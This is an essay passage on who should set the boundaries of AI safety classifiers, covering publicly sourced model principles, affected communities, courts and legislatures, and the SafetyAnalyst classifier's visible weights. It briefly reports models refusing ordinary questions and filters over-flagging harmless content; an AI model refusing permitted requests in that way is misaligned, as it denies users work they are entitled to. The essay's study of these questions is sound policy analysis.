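A statement supported by 90 percent of each group scores 0.81. One supported by 95 percent of one group and 60 percent of the other scores 0.57, so it would miss the cut-off of about 0.72 even though most people in both groups agree with it. The researchers chose this cut-off to get 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own list of principles.

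Caputo objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The formula partly answers this objection because it gives each of the two groups something close to a veto. But a minority that is too small or scattered to form its own group has no veto. The formula also can't help a minority get something adopted if other people don't care about it.

About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's list. The public's principles put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and more of them described what the model should do than what it should avoid. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The one trained on the public's list showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. It also answered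 some questions that the other model refused. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, for example, it explained why scientists think it was real.

People also compared how harmless the two models were. The scores differed by 22 points, which means people preferred one model in about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper calls this score harmlessness in its text and harmfulness in its table, so it's unclear which model did better.

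The experiment is good evidence that public input can change a model, but weaker evidence that the public decided how the model behaves. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate whether the models followed their principles. Participants approved general principles, such as that AI should be respectful, without seeing how a model would apply them. The list didn't rank the principles, so the model had to resolve conflicts between them itself. The sample was also American, so it can't represent users elsewhere.

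A public process for a safety classifier could avoid some of this by asking people to vote on particular cases, such as a photograph of a breast self-examination. Huang and colleagues mention judging cases as a promising direction. Even general principles have an advantage over ordinary labels. Caputo points out that the public can understand and debate principles more easily than the choices of anonymous crowdworkers.

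### The communities most affected

A representative sample of 1,000 people will contain about ten members of a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, though most of a classifier's mistakes may concern that group. Hao and colleagues therefore want developers to centre the experience of marginalised groups when defining safety. Members of a group may recognise a friendly use of a slur that outsiders take for an attack, or an insult that outsiders don't notice. They also suffer both when a filter blocks too much and when it blocks too little, since the same woman may want it to allow her own photographs and catch threats against her.

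Members of a community disagree with each other, which is the usual objection to consulting them. Raters from the targeted groups disagreed about reclaimed slurs, so a developer who consults three volunteers may only be taking sides in an argument among the members. But outsiders have no better claim to settle that argument, so the disagreement is a reason to ask more people and record how their opinions divide.

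A community could also have the power to reopen a decision without the power to write the rule. If its members showed that a filter keeps flagging their ordinary posts or letting through attacks on them, the developer would have to review the evidence and reply.

### Legislatures, courts and the company's own speech

Voters can remove legislators, and courts have to hear both sides and give reasons. No developer or standards body is accountable in these ways. Laws also bind companies that would never join a voluntary scheme, which matters most when the harm falls on third parties, as with fake nudes.

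But governments may use the power to protect themselves. Mei accuses the Trump administration of punishing speech it disliked while promising to restore free speech, and cites its exclusion of the Associated Press from events in a dispute over a place name. A government can also write the safety test itself. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities have begun to build a national benchmark for AI models. The benchmark addresses concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations, but the authorities could use the same system to enforce a list of forbidden political topics. Courts are the usual protection against such abuse, if they are independent.

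In the United States, legislatures' power to regulate automated moderation depends partly on whether it is the company's own speech. According to Mei, Florida and Texas forbid social media platforms to discriminate between viewpoints, while California and New York require some kinds of moderation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that platforms make protected expressive choices when they apply their own content rules, but it stressed that the record before it was incomplete.

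Austin and Levy (2025), in *Speech Certainty*, argue that the output of a trained classifier isn't speech, because people speak only if they know what they are saying when they say it. They imagine a social network for meat lovers whose programmer writes code to block every post with the word "eggplant". She can be certain what her site will leave out. Another programmer wants a site with only pictures of plums, so she trains a model to recognise them, with 88 percent success. She didn't write the model's rules and can't fully explain them, and her own code contains no reasoning except deference to the model. On this view, the First Amendment wouldn't stop governments from regulating her classifier, though Austin and Levy don't say that governments should.

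The argument covers all trained models equally, but some developers defer to them much more than others. It fits a developer who downloads a detector with undefined categories better than one who writes a policy, labels thousands of examples and corrects the results. The second developer can't foresee every classification, but a newspaper editor who leaves a page to her deputy can't foresee everything on it either, and we still regard the page as the newspaper's speech. Austin and Levy could reply that the deputy, unlike a classifier, knows what he is printing.

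In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, Brown (2026) responds to the claim that an algorithm that only predicts can't express anything. Brown thinks it matters what somebody is trying to predict, and why. For example, an executive who wants to reduce polarisation might promote posts that people on opposing political sides are both likely to enjoy, and her choice of algorithm would then express a view. Brown is discussing recommendations, but the reasoning also seems to cover a developer who picks a strict filter for a children's app. It is harder to apply to a developer who keeps the default setting.

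Mei expects courts that follow current doctrine to treat moderation as editorial judgment and strike down most state mandates, perhaps including duties to explain decisions. Mei considers this outcome a threat to democratic government. A company that won such protection by telling a court that its filter expresses its own judgment would also find it hard to credibly tell the playwright that the classifier made the decision.

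Brown suggests a different role for governments, again for social media. They could use antitrust law or public grants to encourage platforms with different algorithms, without controlling which algorithm any platform chooses. A government could similarly pay for several openly documented safety classifiers. This would reduce dependence on one boundary, but it would do little for the classmate, who is harmed if any one classifier misses the request.

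### Making the weights visible

Whoever decides, people can argue about a classifier's values more easily if they can see them. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *SafetyAnalyst*, built a classifier with this in mind. For each prompt, language models list the people whom an answer might affect, the actions that might harm or benefit them, and the effects of those actions. They also rate how likely, how large and how immediate each effect is. The system looks up a weight for each rating and adds up the effects:

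harmfulness = sum over all effects of (weight for the type of action × likelihood × extent × immediacy)

Benefits count as negative and are discounted. A developer can set all 28 adjustable numbers to match a policy or fit them to the labels of a particular community.

The researchers fitted the weights to 500 labeled prompts. Defamation received the highest weight, above harm to children, and a benefit counted for only 7.59 percent as much as a harm, so it would take about 13 benefits to outweigh one comparable harm. Nobody on the team had chosen these values. A parent might object to ranking defamation above harm to children, and a novelist might object to counting benefits for so little. With an ordinary guard model, neither would have known there was anything to object to.

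Li and colleagues suspect that the original labels gave too little credit to helpful answers. But some of the listed benefits may deserve their low weight. When a prompt asked for reasons businesses shouldn't hire homeless people, one supposed benefit of answering was that officials could use the harmful answer as evidence for better regulation.

SafetyAnalyst's average F1 score was 81.2, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard and 81.6 for GPT-4. Only about a tenth of the test prompts came from the one collection that the paper describes as including harmless prompts, so the average is a weak measure of over-flagging. SafetyAnalyst is also slow, taking about six seconds per prompt compared with 0.2 for WildGuard.

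The weights don't expose every value choice. A language model still decides who might be affected and how badly, and adding up harms and benefits lets many small benefits outweigh a serious injury to one person. Li and colleagues accept that such a sum isn't enough for safe decisions. Making the weights visible also doesn't settle who should set them, though it would give a public panel or a legislature something definite to vote on.

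### What the decider would owe

People have a better reason to accept a boundary they dislike if they can read the policy, learn how often it fails for people like them, get an explanation for a decision and have a mistake corrected. The candidates differ in how much of this they can provide.

| Who decides | Published policy | Error rates by group | Reasons | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Can publish its rules and thresholds | Can measure them on its own model | Can explain a refusal if it keeps records | Can change the filter or retrain |
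| Standards body | Can publish its definitions | Can require tests | Can explain the rule, seldom a single verdict | Can revise the list |
| Deployer or user | Can publish its prompt | Often has too little data | Can explain its own rule | Can edit the prompt but not the model |
| Representative public | Can publish the principles it adopts | Needs the developer's figures | Votes alone give none | Can vote again |
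| Affected communities | Can propose rules | Can spot errors that others miss | Can explain why something is harmful or harmless | Need the developer to act |
| Legislatures and courts | Have to publish laws | May be able to require them | Courts give them | Appeals, which are slow |

Only the developer appears able to do everything in the table, since it has the finished model and can retrain it. So even if somebody else writes the rule, most of these duties fall on the developer. But a developer that has downloaded a detector with undefined categories can't meet even the first duty.

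Publishing a policy helps people who want to get around it. A developer may reasonably keep its test prompts private, as MLCommons does, but definitions and error rates are much less useful to them. Hao and colleagues propose comparing how often a system fails on prompts that name a group with how often it fails on prompts that name none, and keeping the difference below a limit to be set in a policy. Once a developer has published the difference, other people can argue about whether it is small enough.

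Correction is the hardest duty to meet because people need it at different speeds. If a filter wrongly removed a photographer's pictures from the training data, the photographer gains nothing from a correction until the developer trains another model, and may be content if the labels are right by then. A woman depicted in a fake nude can't wait that long, so the developer also needs an output filter that it can change the same day.
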